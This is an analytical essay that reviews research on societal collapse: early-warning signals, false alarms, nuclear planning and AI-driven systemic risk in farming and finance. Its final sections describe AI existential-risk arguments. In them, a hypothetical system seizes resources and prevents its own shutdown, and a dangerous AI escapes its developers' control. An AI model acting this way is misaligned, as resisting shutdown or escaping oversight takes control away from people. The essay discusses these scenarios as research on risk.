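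As the landscape slowly changes, the valley gets shallower until no ridge is left to hold the ball. At that tipping point the ball rolls into the other valley, and restoring the old landscape won't bring it back, just as cutting the fertilizer didn't clear the lake in the earlier example.

Before the ball escapes, the ground around it flattens, and the force that returns it to the bottom weakens. The ball therefore recovers more slowly from each knock, which scientists call critical slowing down. Each knock arrives before the ball has recovered from the last, so the knocks add up and the ball wanders further.

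Suppose a region's harvest recovers half of any remaining shortfall each year. A loss of 100 sacks shrinks to 50 after one year and about 13 after three. If the harvest recovers only a tenth each year, 73 sacks are still missing after three years. With the same random weather, the variance of the harvest (a measure of how widely it swings) would be about four times as large in the second case. An observer who saw slower recoveries and wider swings could suspect trouble before any collapse.

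### Why some collapses give no warning

The ball can also leave a valley that hasn't flattened. One large knock may carry it over the ridge. Or the other valley may deepen and become more stable, while the ground around the ball stays the same. Hagstrom and Levin mention diamond, which would be more stable as graphite but stays diamond because the barrier between the two is so high. Measuring how diamond responds to small knocks wouldn't reveal that a more stable form exists.

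So warnings appear when the valley itself is disappearing. Hagstrom and Levin think many social collapses may happen this way, and they use the example of a bundle of fibers that share a load equally. As the load increases, the weaker fibers snap and pass their share to the rest, which may cause more to snap. These chains of breakages are small at first but grow as the bundle nears its limit, until one chain destroys it.

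The ten suppliers from the earlier example share a load in the same way, but they all have the same limit. If demand rose slowly, they would all fail at once, with no smaller failures beforehand to learn from. The fiber bundle has small failures before it collapses because its fibers vary somewhat in strength.

Hagstrom and Levin tried to predict when a simulated bundle would fail from its record of breakages. They fitted one model in which the breakages led to total failure and another in which they only grew smoothly. With data from the first 40% of the bundle's life, the smooth-growth model fitted better. From 60% onward, the failure model fitted clearly better, and its predicted time of failure approached the true one. This is a good result, but the researchers knew which kind of failure to look for. They ask whether societies will ever provide enough data for the same method, and note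 that similar patterns can come before a gradual, reversible change that harms nobody.

Ciliberti found that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until the end, so their size gave no warning of collapse. Only longer-lived empires tended to shrink first, over roughly the last fifth of their existence.

### Why false alarms are common

Researchers usually look for warning signs in systems they already know collapsed. Hagstrom and Levin call the resulting error the prosecutor's fallacy. Even if most collapses followed a warning sign, most warning signs may not lead to a collapse, because stable systems can also produce them by chance.

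The rarer collapse is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 1,000 states each faced Harper's risk of 0.35% a year, about 34 would end within ten years. A test that flagged 80% of those states and 10% of the others would be right about roughly 27 states and wrong about roughly 97, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A government might still benefit from storing extra grain after each alarm, since grain is useful anyway, but not from abandoning its capital each time.

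The slower recoveries among the Pueblo and similar findings for Europe's first farmers are open to this objection, because researchers knew in both cases when the crises came. A fairer test would be to apply the same measure to many societies, including ones that survived, and count the false alarms.

### Only one global system

All these statistics depend on many cases, and there is only one worldwide economy. Harper writes that the world-system as a whole has never collapsed. The editors would presumably disagree, since they count the years from 1914 to 1945 as a collapse, but that is still only one case. Unlike past states, a global system also has no neighbors that could trade with the survivors, take them in or conquer them.

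The survival of the order built after 1945 is also weak evidence about its risk of collapse. With a 1% risk every year, it would still have had about a 44% chance of lasting until 2026. With a 0.1% risk, the chance would have been about 92%. Cutting the annual risk tenfold would therefore only about double the chance of surviving this long.

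## What does the argument say about AI and other dangerous technologies?

*How Worlds Collapse* has a chapter on nuclear weapons but none on AI. Nuclear weapons don't fit easily into the editors' argument, because a nuclear war could destroy even a society that had plenty of slack and no hidden weakness.

### Weapons built to cause collapse

Mian and Pelopidas (2022), in *Producing Collapse*, argue that planning for nuclear war means planning the end of civilization. They borrow the historian E. P. Thompson's term "exterminist structure" for the weapons and the laboratories, officials and ideas that sustain them. In the book's other cases, people were uncertain when collapse would come or what would cause it. Mian and Pelopidas point out that with nuclear weapons, the rulers of a few states could decide when it happens.

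US nuclear planners knew roughly how much destruction their plans would cause. In 1961 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people the current war plan would kill. They answered 600 million within six months, not counting Americans killed in retaliation. In 1964 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that about 400 nuclear weapons could destroy the Soviet Union as a national society, and by 1967 the United States had more than 31,000.

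One reason for the growth was a self-reinforcing loop. A government that wants to limit the damage to its own country plans to destroy the enemy's weapons before they can be launched. Cautious planners assume this may take more than one weapon for each enemy weapon. If both sides want twice as many weapons as the other has, they can never both have enough.

Mian and Pelopidas write that a nuclear war could start with a deliberate, accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized strike. Perrow's theory of normal accidents helps explain how malfunctions and false alarms could start one, especially since a missile can travel 10,000 km in about 24 minutes, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. The theory doesn't explain a deliberate strike, in which every part of the system would be working as intended.

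The chapter also explains why the danger attracts so little attention. Officials have to persuade allies, enemies and the public that their control of the weapons is perfect, so they have good reason to hide lapses. A French Mirage IV bomber once took off with a nuclear weapon under its wing because of a technical failure. Admiral Philippon, President de Gaulle's chief of staff, admitted in his memoirs that he had never reported it to the president. This secrecy makes early warnings harder to get, since the people who know most about near misses may be the least willing to report them.

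### Collapse and extinction

Even a nuclear war that ended civilization might not cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the research, cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people. Most of the danger comes from smoke, which could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Another research team expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

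An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Haydn Belfield's chapter, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", connects this idea to the rest of *How Worlds Collapse*. Belfield thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, but can't rule out either. Belfield is more concerned with which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

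Even if the editors are right that the modern world could collapse, they would need a further argument to show that such a collapse could lead to an existential catastrophe.

### When harmless inventions add up

The editors' 2022 paper cites an attempt at such an argument, Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. Manheim starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are good inventions, gray balls are mixed, and black balls by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Manheim argues that a civilization could fail without drawing a black ball, because the white and gray ones build up into a system with too many parts that all have to work.

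Suppose a system needs every one of its N parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others. Then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

Manheim's example of a simple system is an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a year, the farm would have about a 3% chance of failing. A modern farm also depends on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If it needed 30 things, each with the same 1% chance of failing, its chance of failing would be about 26%.

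Real farms do better than this because they can replace or do without many of the parts. Manheim also accepts that computer networks are sturdy because engineers designed them to be, but engineers design for the faults they expect. Car makers had tried to protect their supply chains before the 2011 tsunami in Japan, but only discovered afterwards that all their suppliers of metallic paint got their pigment from one factory.

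Manheim thinks moderately good maintenance may even make the eventual failure worse. Firms spend enough to make failures rare but not to rule them out, for the same reason they keep too little slack. The system keeps growing between failures. Meanwhile, people scrap the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it retire, so there is no simpler system to return to.

Manheim's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will increase until complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps giving up resilience for efficiency. The second is that growth never makes people so rich that they can easily afford backups. The third is that some weaknesses stay hard to find until something breaks. AI could undermine this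 last assumption by finding flaws in software and supply chains early.

"Almost certain" is also less dramatic than it sounds, because even a constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Whether the yearly risk is rising matters more. Manheim gives plausible reasons to think it is, but no measurements.

### What the editors wrote about AI in 2021

All four editors wrote about AI elsewhere, in a paper with Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre and ten others. It came out before today's general-purpose models and covers farming, forestry and fisheries. The draft, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), maps 339 companies that were developing AI, sensors or robots for these industries. Investors put $8.5 billion into the field between 2007 and 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence,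 Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the published version. The United States had the most companies, but China had almost three and a half times as much investment.

The team also counted key words in 186 documents that set out principles for the responsible use of AI. Words about climate and the environment were much rarer than words about transparency, bias and accountability. Only 14% of the companies the team checked had made their data policies public.

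These figures show what companies and rule-makers were paying attention to, but they don't measure the risk of a cascade. Galaz and colleagues base their case for that risk on Perrow. They argue that even if every farmer in a region manages the equipment properly, a fault could spread through the network connecting the farms and into the regional food supply. This is plausible, but it's an inference from a general theory, and they describe many of the risks as tentative.

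There is better evidence for the conflict between efficiency and resilience, because it has already happened in industrial farming. Farms that specialized in a few crops got high yields but lost much of the variety of plants and animals that had protected them against droughts and new pests. Automation is most profitable on large farms, so it could encourage even larger and more uniform fields, and farmers could lose local knowledge that no one has recorded as data.

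The draft lists five risks, but the abstract of the journal version, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), lists four and leaves out misinformation. The four are cascades, loss of resilience, biased algorithms and unequal access to the technology. The last two are systemic in the editors' sense only under certain conditions. For example, if a program trained on large farms gives bad advice to one small farmer, that farmer loses a crop, but the whole region may go short of food if every small farmer there follows the same advice.

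In the draft, Galaz and colleagues complain that proposals for regulating AI mostly deal with individual risks, such as whether a product is safe for its buyer. A regulator who works this way can miss risks that appear only when products are considered together, as the inspector did by checking the ten suppliers one at a time.

### Many users, few models

The argument about shared advice matters more now that the same few general-purpose models serve many industries. Finance is the clearest example. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). The report ranks eleven features of AI that could make financial crises more likely or worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first, followed by the small number of providers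 and the similarity of the models that different firms use.

Similar trading models can do harm even when the firms using them have no direct dealings with one another. If many funds use such models, they may all react to the same bad news by selling the same shares in the same minute. The price then falls, which may trigger more selling by the models.

Dependence on a single provider is a different problem from a cascade, as the earlier example of ten suppliers shows. Each supplier had a limit of 120 units and a 1% chance of failing in any month. Together they could survive one failure but not two at once, which happened in about 0.43% of months. Now suppose all ten adopt the same AI scheduling service. It cuts each supplier's own failures to 0.2% of months, but the service breaks down in 0.5% of months and stops all ten at once.

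Each supplier now fails in about 0.7% of months instead of 1%, so each is pleased with the service. Yet the chance that the whole system fails has risen to about 0.52%. Slack also helps much less. Before the change, raising every supplier's limit to 130 would have cut the chance of total failure to about 0.01%, but now it would only cut it to 0.5%. The suppliers need a second service that doesn't share the first one's faults, or a way to work without either.

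Cecchetti and colleagues add that people trust AI too much when it has performed well in good times, even though a model trained on past data may perform badly in an unprecedented crisis. They also expect failures to spread between industries. For example, the failure of an AI system that runs a power grid or telephone network could halt digital payments and trading and start a financial crisis.

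According to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*, the Canadian Securities Administrators, a group of regulators, also warned in their systemic risk report for 2025 that heavy reliance on a few AI models could harm liquidity (how easily investors can buy and sell) and affect volatility.

These are warnings about what could happen, and Cecchetti and colleagues want more research on how much the financial sector uses AI and how it could do harm. Some of their proposals would help whatever the cause of a crisis. For example, better circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast, would loosen the coupling and give people time to think. But financial supervisors have no authority over the main companies developing AI.

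### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The editors use "systemic risk" for a disruption that spreads through links. In the EU's AI Act of 2024, the phrase means a risk, specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

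The two meanings overlap because the Act's definition mentions harm that can spread widely. But a risk can easily meet one definition and not the other. A very capable model that could help a terrorist design a weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act, even if no network would fail as a result. If thousands of banks relied on one simple forecasting program, the risk would be systemic in the editors' sense, though the program might be far below the Act's threshold.

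The Act partly addresses the complaint by Galaz and colleagues, since it regulates general-purpose models as well as the products made with them. But it still mostly regulates models one at a time. Cecchetti and colleagues say that current AI rules, including the Act, focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, and so may not go far enough on systemic risk, meaning risk that spreads.

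### Catastrophe without a cascade

Many people's worries about AI don't depend on a network failure. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction is losing control of a system that is better than humans at thinking and planning.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two ideas behind this fear. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The second is that many goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as getting more resources and preventing a shutdown. An AI told to prove a theorem might therefore seize the world's resources to build more computers, without any malice toward the people who needed those resources.

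John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyze an argument with just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise is about tight coupling or a lack of slack. The argument is controversial, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many research leaders think such outcomes are highly unlikely. But if it is right, AI could destroy even a well-run world with ample reserves.

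Misuse of AI fits the editors' argument better. AI may speed up biological research, including the development of dangerous pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario, in which one or more engineered diseases disrupt food, water, power and law enforcement. The cause could be a deliberate attack, but much of the harm would come from the failure of services that depend on one another. Stored food and backup power would save lives regardless of who released the diseases or why.

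### Whether smaller harms could add up

Kasirzadeh contrasts sudden, "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. The harms include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. People could survive each of these alone, but they can make one another worse. For example, if false stories have led people to distrust official announcements, a cyberattack on one bank may start a run on others, whatever the government says.

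In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses this distinction to reply to Hawthorne and his co-authors. Vredenburgh suspects that many people in the AI safety debate think too narrowly about how existential threats arise.

The accumulative account is close to the editors' own, since in both a society weakens from within before a shock brings it down. This also makes it hard to test, because after a collapse almost any earlier harm can look like a cause. Unlike a decisive catastrophe, an accumulative one might give some warning, as smaller failures become larger or more frequent.

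The weakest step is the last one, from collapse to unrecoverable collapse. If Belfield is right that people would probably recover, accumulated harms could cause enormous suffering without being an existential catastrophe. So Kasirzadeh's account seems to explain how AI could cause a collapse more convincingly than how it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Smaller harms could still make a decisive catastrophe more likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance in some decade that a dangerous AI system escapes its developers' control, and that healthy institutions would fail to contain it one time in ten. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.5%. If years of smaller harms have weakened institutions so that they would fail four times in ten, the risk is 2%. Resilience matters a great deal in this case, even though a lack of it didn't cause the escape. But if the system is so capable that even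 healthy institutions would almost always fail, the risk is close to 5% in both cases, and resilience hardly matters. How much the editors' argument applies to this danger therefore depends on how far such a system would outmatch the people and other AI systems trying to stop it.
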